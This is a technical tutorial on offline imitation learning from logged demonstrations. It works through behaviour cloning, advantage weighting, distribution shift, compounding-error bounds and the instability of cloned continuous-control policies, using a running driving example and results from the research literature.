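# Imitation learning from logged data: exponentially weighted objectives and distribution shift

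## Learning to act from a fixed log

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of what someone did. Steering software can learn from hours of human driving, a robot arm from an operator who guides it by remote control, and a language model from text that people wrote. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. In the offline form of the problem, the program has only the recording. It cannot try an action to see what happens, or ask the person what to do in a situation that the recording lacks.

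Logs of this kind are a by-product of ordinary work. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of sales conversations that a company's staff hold with customers anyway and hospital treatment histories, where physicians chose the treatments and nobody would let a partly trained program experiment on patients. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) uses replays of people playing a mobile battle game, for which there was no perfect simulator to practise in. Such a log usually comes from many people, and nobody recorded how likely each person was to choose each action.

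### A log of 1,000 drives

For example, a log might record 1,000 drives by drivers who range from careful to reckless. Each drive is cut into 100 decisions, so the log has 100,000 entries. Each entry has a *state* s (the car's speed, its position in the lane, its heading and the distance to the car in front), an *action* a (what the driver did with the wheel) and a *reward* r, which here is 1 if the car is in its lane after the step and 0 otherwise. The number of decisions in one drive is the *horizon*, H = 100. The usual theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

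A *policy* π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The policy that produced the log is the *behaviour policy* μ. When the log comes from many drivers, μ(a|s) is the fraction of the entries in state s that have action a, so μ may not describe any single driver.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the drive. Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which the driving example leaves out. Three expected returns then do most of the work:

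- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the log's usual mix of driving continues.
- Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s, with the usual mix of driving from then on.
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the gain or loss from choosing a.

Suppose a car has drifted towards the right-hand edge of the road with 60 steps to go. Of the logged drivers in this state, 70% steered back and 30% held the wheel straight. The expected return is 50 for steering back and 30 for holding straight. The value of the state is then 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44, so steering back has an advantage of +6 and holding straight an advantage of −14. Weighted by how often the drivers chose each action, the advantages sum to zero, as they do in every state (Murphy derives this in *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

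An advantage therefore measures how good an action is compared with the actions usually logged in that state. If a reckless driver is already half off the road and brakes well, the braking can have a large positive advantage even though the return is poor. Conversely, a careless move early in an otherwise excellent drive can be followed by a high return that it did nothing to produce.

### What behaviour cloning minimises

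Behaviour cloning picks the policy with the smallest average negative log-probability of the logged actions:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), with N = 100,000 in the driving log.

An entry adds 0 to the sum if the policy gives the logged action probability 1, and 2.3 (using natural logarithms) if it gives that action probability 0.1. The sum weights every entry equally and does not include rewards.

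Minimising this loss is the same as minimising a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single state,

KL(μ‖π) = Σₐ μ(a|s) log [μ(a|s) / π(a|s)].

The KL divergence from the logged drivers' policy μ to the new policy π is the average, over actions drawn from μ, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each action is under μ than under π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping μ and π generally changes its value.

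Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives two terms. The first is the expected negative log-probability of the drivers' actions under π, which is the cloning loss. The second depends only on the entropy of μ, which measures how unpredictable the drivers' choices were, so changing π does not affect it. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, therefore write cloning as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the learned one, averaged over the states the demonstrator visited.

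Here is the arithmetic for three candidate policies at the edge of the road. The returns are calculated as if the driving follows the logged mix after that one decision.

| Probability of steering back | Cloning loss | KL divergence from the drivers | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 48 |

The best clone holds straight 30% of the time, as the drivers did. A policy that steers back 90% of the time would drive better, but its loss is higher than that of a policy that chooses by coin flip.

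### Bad actions in the log

A larger log does not help with this. With a million drives by the same drivers, the clone would reproduce the 70/30 split more exactly. Wang and colleagues write that plain cloning "makes no distinction between 'good' and 'bad' actions". The direction of the KL divergence makes this worse, because the loss rises steeply when a policy gives a very low probability to anything the drivers did fairly regularly, so the clone has to keep some probability on reckless driving.

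*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that plain cloning worked less well when the demonstrators were less skilled. Six people remotely controlled a simulated robot arm, each giving 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On a task of moving a drink can between bins, a policy cloned from the experienced pair's 100 demonstrations succeeded 83% of the time, against 57% for the inexperienced pair's 100. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a rod, the figures were 59% and 22%. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's doubled the data for the nut task but lowered success from 59% to 47%. All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested every saved version of each policy in the simulator and reported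 the best one, which someone with only a log cannot do.

In the same experiments, some of the apparent damage from bad operators' data came from a poor choice of inputs to the policy. When Mandlekar and colleagues gave the cloned policy a memory of recent observations, the gap in success rate between good and bad operators' data almost closed on the can task (99% against 92%). On the nut task, adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best now raised success from 66% to 73%. People act partly on what they saw a moment ago, and a policy without memory cannot reproduce that. Clumsy demonstrations also contain many sound steps that a policy can learn from.

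### A policy that chooses its own later inputs

The other problem would remain if every driver in the log were excellent. Cloning borrows its method from tasks such as labelling photographs, where a wrong label on one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In driving it does. The probability of a whole drive τ under a policy π is

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ),

where d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states and T describes how the car and road respond to an action. Replacing the drivers' policy μ with a clone changes only the factor π, but it changes it at every one of the 100 steps, and each step's state depends on all the actions before it. The cloning loss averages over the states that the drivers reached. The clone will act in the states that the clone reaches. This difference between the two sets of states is *distribution shift*.

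A small error is enough to start distribution shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot's camera shows something that no demonstration contained. A low loss on the log guarantees little about how the policy will perform in such states. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

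Researchers met this problem with ALVINN, one of the first neural networks to steer a real vehicle, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image of the road and produced a steering direction for a converted Chevrolet van. Its first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures that showed the road from many positions, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on real human driving, but he foresaw that the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, and a competent driver provides hardly any.

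The eventual solution was to generate examples of the car out of place. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each shifted position. Each frame of good driving became fifteen examples, fourteen of which showed the car out of place. With these added examples, about five minutes of human driving was enough to train the network to drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

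The trick worked because road geometry lets us calculate both what a displaced camera would see and which way to steer from there. No comparable formula can turn one patient's record in a hospital log into that of a sicker patient, with the right treatment attached.

ALVINN's training scheme also had to cope with bad actions, in this case the driver's occasional steering mistakes. The network learned from a rolling set of 200 images. Pomerleau mainly replaced images for which the network already predicted the steering well, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the curves. Under that rule alone, the mistakes would have accumulated in the set because the network never learned to predict them, so Pomerleau also discarded some images at random.

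Mixed quality and distribution shift can occur separately. A website's log of which headline it showed each visitor can be full of bad choices, but the site makes only one decision per visitor, so no choice affects what comes next. ALVINN learned from a good driver, but its training data still lacked states it needed. When both problems are present, as in the log of 1,000 drives, fixing one can make the other worse. The reckless drivers are the ones who reached the edge of the road, and some of them got back. Throwing out their drives removes bad actions but also most of the examples of recovery.

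Weighting the log entries differently can substantially reduce the influence of bad actions. At the edge of the road, it can turn a 70/30 split between good and bad actions into 90/10, because the log contains both. It can also make rare states count for more. But it cannot help on the gravel shoulder if no driver ever touched it, because the log has no entries there to weight.

### Three tasks that start from the same log

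What a learner can achieve from a log depends on who produced it and what it recorded. In the simplest task, the log comes from a demonstrator worth copying and contains no rewards. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) formalize this task. The learner is given a set of complete runs by the demonstrator and, without seeing the rewards, must find a policy whose expected total reward falls as little as possible below the demonstrator's. They do not assume that the demonstrator is optimal.

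With a mixed log that includes rewards, the learner may do better than the average driver. In this setting, Wang and colleagues change behaviour cloning only by multiplying each logged example by the exponential of its estimated advantage. Training still uses only actions that somebody took. Where rewards are missing, other signals of quality can replace them. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists several, including confidence scores for individual demonstrations and a classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from the rest.

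Full offline reinforcement learning has the most ambitious goal, which is to find the best policy the log can support, even if no one in the log behaved that way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is attractive wherever experiments are expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical. But the learner must answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, which ask what would happen under courses of action that differ from those in the data, and no entry in the log can correct a wrong answer. Rewards and a more sophisticated algorithm also do not guarantee better results. On experienced operators' demonstrations of the can task, plain cloning reached 83%, while the two offline reinforcement learning methods that Mandlekar and colleagues tried reached 62% and 21%.

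The distinction between the last two tasks is partly a choice of label. Murphy classifies the exponentially weighted methods as offline reinforcement learning, and they are indeed designed to increase reward. For someone with a log, it is more useful to ask whether training ever relies on an estimate for an action that nobody took.

### Importance weighting

All reweighting methods draw on importance weighting, the standard way to use data from one distribution to estimate something about another. Each example's weight is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. At the edge of the road, the drivers steered back 70% of the time and held straight 30% of the time, with expected returns of 50 and 30. To estimate the expected return of a policy that steers back 90% of the time, we multiply each steering-back entry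 by 0.9/0.7 (about 1.29) and each holding-straight entry by 0.1/0.3 (about 0.33). The weighted average is 0.7 × (0.9/0.7) × 50 + 0.3 × (0.1/0.3) × 30 = 48, which is the new policy's expected return, while the unweighted average is 44. The method is fragile for whole drives because the ratios multiply, and a hundred factors of 0.9/0.7 give one drive a weight of about 80 billion. Murphy therefore warns that such methods work well only when the new policy is close to the old one. They also require the drivers' action probabilities, which a log like this one does not contain. The exponential weight of Wang and colleagues does not need these probabilities, but it serves a different purpose. It favors some actions over others, and does not convert the drivers' distribution of states into the one the new policy will produce.

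### The order of work

A sensible first step with such a log is to predict how far a plain clone would drift over a run, and whether continuous controls such as a steering wheel would make the drift worse. If the demonstrators were good and the drift is tolerable, a plain clone may be enough. If the log is of mixed quality, the next step is to weight the better actions more heavily, which requires estimating each action's advantage and deciding how sharply to favour the high ones. Correcting for the mix of states in the log comes after that, because it needs further estimates that can themselves be wrong. The resulting method then needs to be compared with simpler and more elaborate ones, on language models as well as robots, and to pass whatever tests are possible before deployment. If those tests reveal situations that the log never covered, the next step is to collect new data, for instance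 by asking the demonstrators what they would do in the states that the trained policy reaches.

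## How a cloned policy's errors build up

To estimate roughly how much a clone will lose, we need the length of a run, the clone's error rate per decision, and the loss from a wrong action. The run length is in the log. We can guess the error rate at first, then measure it by training a quick clone on part of the log and counting its mistakes on the rest. Estimating the loss from a wrong action usually requires knowledge of the task.

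It helps to begin with a simpler log than the mixed one, from a single good driver who always does the same thing in the same state. A mistake is then any action that differs from the driver's. (This definition suits a short menu of actions. A steering wheel can take any angle, so a clone is always slightly off, and in some tasks that error grows exponentially over a run.)

Suppose the clone makes a mistake on 1% of decisions in the states that the driver reached, and a drive has 100 decisions. If each mistake lost only that step's reward, the clone would lose an average of 1 step of reward per drive. At the other extreme, the car leaves its lane at the first mistake and never gets back. The clone earns the reward at step t only if it has made no mistake in t decisions, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. These probabilities add up to 62.8 over the 100 steps, so the clone loses an average of about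 37 steps of reward per drive.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a general bound on this loss that grows with the square of the horizon. A short derivation follows, in which the *shortfall* is the demonstrator's expected return minus the clone's.

1. Let ε be the clone's error rate per decision, averaged over the states on the demonstrator's drives. The chance of at least one mistake in H decisions is at most Hε, because the chance that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.
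2. Start the clone and the demonstrator in the same state, with the same luck in how the road and the other cars behave. Until the clone's first mistake, both pass through the same states and earn the same rewards. On at least a fraction 1 − Hε of drives there is no mistake, and the two returns are equal.
3. On the remaining drives, the clone can lose at most everything that a drive can pay. If that amount is R, the shortfall is at most R × Hε.
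4. When each step pays at most 1, R equals H, and the shortfall is at most H²ε.

| Error rate per decision | Horizon | Steps lost if mistakes have no after-effects | Steps lost if the car never recovers | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114.3 | 400 |

If a car never recovers from a mistake, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples its loss at an error rate of 0.1% per step. At 1% the loss only triples, because 63% of the 100-step drives already contain a mistake. The bound is useless at a 1% error rate because it is no lower than the maximum possible loss.

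Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. At a 1% error rate, the formula they give yields about 29 wrong outputs in 100. That is fewer than 37 because a later error can cancel an earlier one.

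The derivation also suggests that the share of drives with at least one mistake is a better measurement than ε, since steps 2 and 3 need only that share. A log of complete drives is enough to estimate it. One can hold out 100 drives, run the clone on each logged state, and count the drives on which its action ever differs from the driver's. If 100 mistakes fall at random among the 10,000 decisions, about 63 drives contain at least one, and the shortfall is at most about 63 steps. If the same 100 mistakes fall in five drives, 20 in each, the limit is about 5 steps, although the error rate per decision is 1% in both cases. The check works only if the driver always takes the same action in the same state. If the driver sometimes steers back and sometimes does not, even a perfect clone will often differ from the logged action.

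### What one mistake costs

On most roads, one mistake does less damage than in the worst case. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the largest expected loss from taking one wrong action and then handing control back to the demonstrator. Later authors call it *recoverability*. u is small and does not grow with the horizon H if the demonstrator can return to the lane within a few steps of any mistake, but it can be as large as H if one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive. In the mixed log, holding the wheel straight at the edge of the road has an advantage of −14, so u is at least 14 when the demonstrator is the logged mix of drivers.

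Ross and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most u × H × ε′, where ε′ is the clone's error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches. They compare a run in which the clone makes the first t decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest with a run in which the clone makes one more decision before the demonstrator takes over. Only that decision has changed, and it adds at most u to the shortfall if the clone gets it wrong. Adding up these increases over all H steps gives the bound. At an error rate of 1%, the clone loses at most 1 step in 100 if u = 1 and at most 14 in 100 if u = 14.

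The value of ε′ cannot be measured from the log. A clone with a 1% error rate on the driver's states might be wrong every time on the gravel shoulder, where the driver never went, even if the driver could have got back from there in three steps. A small u therefore helps only a clone that has learned to recover, and an offline clone may have had no examples of recovery to learn from. This is why recoverability appears mostly in guarantees for methods such as DAgger, in which the demonstrator says what to do in states that the learner has reached.

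### Fitting whole drives

For years the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical argument against behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that it is too pessimistic for clones trained in the usual way, by minimising *log loss*, the average negative log-probability of the logged actions. A policy affects the probability of a whole drive only through its action probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss also gives the logged drives the highest probability. Minimising log loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, which has a known convergence rate when the candidate policies include the one that produced the logs.

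The analysis measures closeness by the *squared Hellinger distance* between two distributions P and Q over whole drives τ:

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

It is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no drive in common. Let n be the number of logged drives and |Π| the number of policies that the model can represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the clone's drives and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues then prove that the shortfall against a deterministic demonstrator is at most 4R × D², which gives

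shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The older analysis gave R × H × log(|Π|/δ)/n, up to a constant. The factor H has gone.

The 37-step calculation is still right for a clone whose mistakes are scattered at a rate of 1%, but the estimate of how many such mistakes can remain after training on n drives changes. The older argument assumed both an error rate per decision as high as about log|Π|/n and mistakes spread so thinly that they ruin as many drives as possible. These two worst cases cannot occur together, because a policy that makes one mistake on a large share of drives also disagrees with a large share of the logged drives, so it fits the log badly and is not selected in training. The policies that fit well are wrong on at most about log|Π|/n of all drives, however many mistakes they make on each of those.

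With 1,000 drives, R = 100, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound on the shortfall is 14 steps. But just 20 yes-or-no settings produce about a million candidates, and a neural network allows vastly more. The formula is much more useful for seeing how the shortfall scales with the number and length of drives than for predicting the shortfall of a particular network.

The result depends on these conditions:

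- The demonstrator is *realisable*, meaning that one of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's.
- The policy shares its parameters across steps, as a single network does when it makes all 100 decisions. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| itself grows in proportion to H.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. The bound is free of the horizon only if R is too, as when a run pays 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. In the driving example each step pays 1, so R = H and the shortfall grows linearly.

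The log must also consist of complete runs, drawn independently from the same demonstrator. In the table below, C is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, or of the number of candidates for one step if each step has its own policy. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Largest total reward | Deterministic demonstrator, shared parameters | Deterministic demonstrator, separate policy per step | Demonstrator who varies, shared parameters, worst case |
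|---|---|---|---|
| R, whatever the horizon | R·C/n | H·R·C/n | R·√(C/n) |
| H (up to 1 per step) | H·C/n | H²·C/n | H·√(C/n) |

The old quadratic growth remains for separate policies, where asking the demonstrator online does help by replacing R with u. With shared parameters, the H/n rate is the best any method can guarantee across all tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every learner, online or offline, has a shortfall of at least a constant times H/n.

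It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to log loss. A clone trained to minimise the number of mistakes achieves the same rate if the demonstrator is deterministic and training brings the mistakes on the log to exactly zero. If training stops short of zero, the factor H can return. Log loss tolerates imperfect training better, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because the tolerance for log loss is a total over the whole run, while the tolerance for mistakes is an average per step. For example, an excess log loss of 0.01 on every decision adds up to 1 over a 100-step drive.

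### Demonstrators who vary

The right-hand column of the table applies to a mixed log. Even if every driver is consistent, careful and reckless drivers do different things in the same state, so the mixture looks random. The clone must then learn probabilities, which takes more data than learning a rule. With 1,000 visits to the edge of the road, an estimate of the 70% who steer back is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, and halving that error takes 4,000 visits. According to the known results collected in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), halving the permitted shortfall doubles the number of runs needed to clone a deterministic demonstrator and quadruples the number for one whose actions vary. The paper also proves that practising in the environment without seeing rewards does not remove the need for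 these extra runs.

The number of runs needed is proportional to a variance σ², the expected sum over a run of the squared advantages of the demonstrator's actions. Only variation that affects the return adds to σ². If some drivers pass a parked car a little wider than others and all arrive equally well, their choices have zero advantage and add nothing. At the edge of the road, the advantages of +6 and −14 add 0.7 × 6² + 0.3 × 14² = 84 on every visit. In the worst case, σ² reaches H², and the number of runs needed again grows with the square of the horizon. If no single action is much better or worse than usual, σ² and the number of runs grow only in proportion to H.

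All these bounds compare the clone with whoever produced the log. If the log mixes several drivers, a clone with zero shortfall only drives as well as their average. The learners in this theory receive no rewards that could help them do better.

A mixed log also makes the realisability assumption less plausible. A careful driver is usually careful for all 100 decisions, but a clone that sees only the current state may choose like a careful driver at one step and a reckless one at the next, because that state doesn't identify the driver. No such policy can reproduce the logged distribution of whole drives, even with unlimited data. A policy with memory has a better chance, because the earlier part of a drive shows what sort of driver it is imitating.

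### Longer runs in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks that they could lengthen without making them harder. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The demonstrator was a trained neural network that always took its most probable action. The clone was a new network of the same design, so the demonstrator was realisable. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total was always 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall in Walker2d barely changed with the horizon. In BeamRider, it fell as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

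Performance did get worse with length on two other tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and it failed more often on longer strings. Longer strings also need a more complex policy, so the number of candidate policies has to grow with the horizon, and the theory no longer predicts that performance stays constant. Consistent with this, the size of the demonstrator network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, rose with length. The other task, steering a car around obstacles on a grid, showed a milder form of the same pattern.

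These experiments support the claim about the horizon better than any claim about log loss, because clones trained on squared error did about as well as those trained on log loss on Walker2d and the grid car. Log loss did have a practical advantage in a 500-step Walker2d experiment, where the loss on held-out demonstrations tracked the clone's reward. Clones trained on squared error earned quite different rewards even when their held-out losses were roughly the same.

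### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

Outside the laboratory, a clone is rarely built exactly like its demonstrator. A human driver checks mirrors that the car's camera does not show, and a small network may be unable to represent what a large one does. Theorists call this mismatch *misspecification*, and it makes the clone's error depend on the horizon again.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct a case in which one candidate policy is close to the demonstrator, but minimizing log loss selects another whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is larger by a factor of order H, the number of steps in a run. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.001 and H is 100, the selected policy's is of order 0.1. More data does not help, because the selected policy has the lowest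 expected log loss.

Changing the loss does not remove the problem either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums a loss over steps has a factor of at least order H in the worst case, even when the method queries the demonstrator online. A method that compares whole runs can avoid this factor, but only by solving an optimisation problem that is impractical at any useful size. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant for a simple family of linear models.

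Log loss can even rule out the candidate that would drive best. If a candidate gives probability zero to an action that appears even once in the log, its loss is infinite and training rules it out. In a mixed log, a single reckless swerve therefore eliminates any candidate that never swerves. Practical models usually give every action some probability, which makes the penalty large instead of infinite.

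In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for compounding errors in simulated robots. They trained demonstrators to control a running two-legged figure, a walking dog and a walking humanoid, and let them see the simulator's full state. The clones saw only the three most recent observations, so they could not always tell what the demonstrator was responding to. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the clones' shortfall would stay constant across horizons if errors did not compound. The shortfall rose strongly with the horizon for plain clones and less for clones trained with DAgger, probably because the DAgger clones had learned to recover.

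Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat Walker2d result and suggest that misspecification, more than a shortage of demonstrations, makes errors compound. The comparison is suggestive, but the two results come from papers with different demonstrators, tasks and losses. Song and colleagues trained their clones on squared error, but the choice of loss probably doesn't explain the difference, since squared error and log loss gave similar results on Walker2d. A better test would be to hide more and more of the state from the same clone on the same task.

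Their theory also shows a limit on how much memory can help. Suppose each observation is misleading with a small probability q. If the environment responds predictably, a few observations are enough to work out the true state, and the harm stays on the order of q however long the run is. But if the environment is random enough, past observations give no information about the present state. The gap between the demonstrator's runs and the best possible clone's can then grow on the order of qH, where H is the number of steps, however long the clone's memory is. With q = 1% and H = 100, the clone's runs may have little in common with the demonstrator's.

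The most skilled demonstrator is not always the best one to copy. Song and colleagues compared demonstrators trained under different amounts of disturbance, using a version of the humanoid task with random disturbances to the motors. Some demonstrators trained with more disturbance than the task contained produced better clones than the one trained at the task's own level, and their actions were easier to predict from what the clone could see. Someone choosing among the drivers in a mixed log might therefore check how predictable each driver is as well as how skilled.

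### When the demonstrator sometimes slips

In all the results so far, the clone has to match what the log contains. Someone with a mixed log wants to do better than that. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a simple version of this goal. A good demonstrator with policy π\* slips at each step with probability η and takes an action from some noise distribution ν instead. The log therefore comes from the policy

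π\*_η(a|s) = (1 − η) π\*(a|s) + η ν(a|s),

but the learner's score depends on how close it comes to π\*, the demonstrator without the slips. To make things as easy as possible, the learner knows both η and ν. It adds the known noise to every candidate policy, finds the noisy candidate that best fits the log, and then runs that candidate without the noise.

The method works given enough runs, but the number it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the fraction of steps with slips and H is the horizon. For a horizon of 100, that factor is under 3 with 1% slips, about 187 with 5%, and nearly 8 billion with 20%. The bound also requires that, for any action the candidate policies ever take, the noise never give that action much more probability than those policies do. The guarantee is weaker without this condition, which deterministic policies always satisfy.

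The factor arises because drives without a slip are rare. At a 5% slip rate, the chance of making 100 decisions without a slip is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so a log of 1,000 drives has about six clean ones. If any slip takes the car down a side road for good, a driver who never slips always reaches the last junction, but only about six of the logged drives do. When two candidate policies differ only at that junction, the other 994 or so drives don't help distinguish them. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method avoids the exponential growth, even with a deterministic demonstrator and known noise.

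Asking the same unreliable demonstrator about the learner's own states takes far less data. The learner drives, and the demonstrator names an action at each state the learner reaches. A wrong answer no longer sends the car down the side road, because the learner is driving. The number of rounds needed then grows at most with H². If the demonstrator is deterministic apart from the slips, the number does not depend on the horizon at all, even when the learner does not know η or ν, provided that slips are not too frequent and do not favour one wrong action too heavily. With the reliable demonstrator studied by Foster and colleagues, by contrast, asking questions online gave no general advantage.

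In one experiment, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. With a reliable demonstrator, plain cloning learned fastest. The researchers then corrupted each of the demonstrator's symbols with probability 20% and made every symbol after the first corruption random. Plain cloning learned nothing from this demonstrator, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that the student writes, even after more than a million interactions. The researchers' own variant, which differs mainly in that the student always writes its most probable next symbol during training, reached perfect accuracy. Teacher feedback on the student's own text was therefore not enough by itself. The noise was also harsher than in the theorem, where an error at one step does not make later errors more likely.

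Their other test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from Google as the teacher and the 270-million-parameter model as the student. To make the teacher unreliable, the researchers raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made its choice of words more random and cut its accuracy from 60% to zero. With the reliable teacher, every online method clearly beat plain cloning. With the unreliable one, only one version of the new method learned to solve any problems, while plain cloning and standard distillation stayed at zero. Because the student was much smaller than the teacher, this test mixes slips with misspecification, and the online methods' advantage with the reliable teacher may come entirely from misspecification.

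The 187-fold penalty applies to one kind of mixed log, in which every driver slips now and then and hardly any drive is clean from start to finish. If 200 of the 1,000 drives come from people who drive well throughout, the log contains 200 clean drives, and the difficulty is finding them. The side-road example is also extreme, since on most roads a driver who slips can get back and supply good examples further on. Rewards, which none of these learners are given, could help identify both the careful drivers and the individual slips, but they could not add to the six drives that reached the last junction.

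## Why continuous control is harder to clone

Counting mistakes does not work for continuous actions such as steering. If the driver turns the wheel 3.20 degrees and the clone turns it 3.21, that counts as a mistake, and the clone will make one at practically every step. For a 100-step drive with an error rate of 100%, the quadratic bound allows a loss of 10,000 steps of reward, which is 100 times more than the drive contains.

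*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes the problem precise. Suppose the right action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1, and the learner sees its exact value at n random points. The learner's error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, yet in the worst case its chance of being exactly right at a new point stays at zero. The log-loss guarantee fails for the same reason. Two deterministic policies whose steering angles always differ by a hundredth of a degree never produce the same drive, so the squared Hellinger distance between them is 2, the maximum.

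If we count any steering angle within a tenth of a degree as correct, we need to know how much an error of that size can affect the rest of the drive. Suppose changing an action by one unit changes the expected return by at most L when the clone drives from then on. The clone's expected return then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most L times the sum of the clone's action errors along the demonstrator's drives. L is modest in some systems but grows exponentially with the length of the drive in others.

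### Exponential stability

A system is *exponentially stable* if the effects of a disturbance die away at a geometric rate. To define this, run the system twice, from starting states x₁ and x₁′ and with action sequences u and u′. Some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 must guarantee that

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ₌₁ᵗ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖.

With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a displacement of 10 cm shrinks to at most 3.5 cm in ten steps. Action errors of 0.001 at every step never add up to a displacement of more than 0.01.

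A system is stable in *open loop* if this holds when the actions are fixed in advance. It is stable in *closed loop* with a policy if this holds when the policy chooses actions based on the state and u is a disturbance added to those actions. If the clone is smooth and stable in closed loop, L has a limit that does not depend on the horizon. But the clone can be unstable even when the system is stable in open loop and the demonstrator is stable in closed loop.

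### Two systems that the log cannot tell apart

The proof uses a state with two coordinates, x and y. There are two possible systems, both stable in open loop, and each has its own demonstrator who keeps it stable. Near the origin, x is always 0 in the demonstrations. When x is 0, the two systems respond identically and their demonstrators act identically, so the learner cannot tell which system is real from any number of demonstrations.

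The clone has to copy the demonstrated response to y, but the demonstrations don't show how to respond to x. Near the origin, a smooth policy's response to x is roughly a × x for some number a. For one choice of the constants in the proof, each step then multiplies x by 1.27 + a in the first system and by −0.93 + a in the second. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, so a must be between −2.27 and −0.27 in the first system and between −0.07 and 1.93 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.17, makes deviations grow by 10% a step in either system.

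Applying no control would be safe, because both systems settle on their own. In the first system, however, the influence of y stabilizes x, and the demonstrated response to y cancels that influence. A clone that copies this response accurately therefore removes the stabilizing influence.

Something must also move the clone off x = 0 in the first place. In the full construction, some runs start in a separate region where the correct first action is a complicated function of the starting state. The demonstrator lands exactly on x = 0, but the clone has learned the function only approximately and lands slightly to one side. If it lands 0.001 away and the deviation grows by 10% a step, the deviation is 0.001 × 1.1ᵗ after t steps.

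| Steps | Initial error 0.001 | Initial error 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 75 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

If the edge of the lane is 1 unit away, the car crosses it at step 73. A clone that fits the demonstrations ten times as accurately crosses it at step 97.

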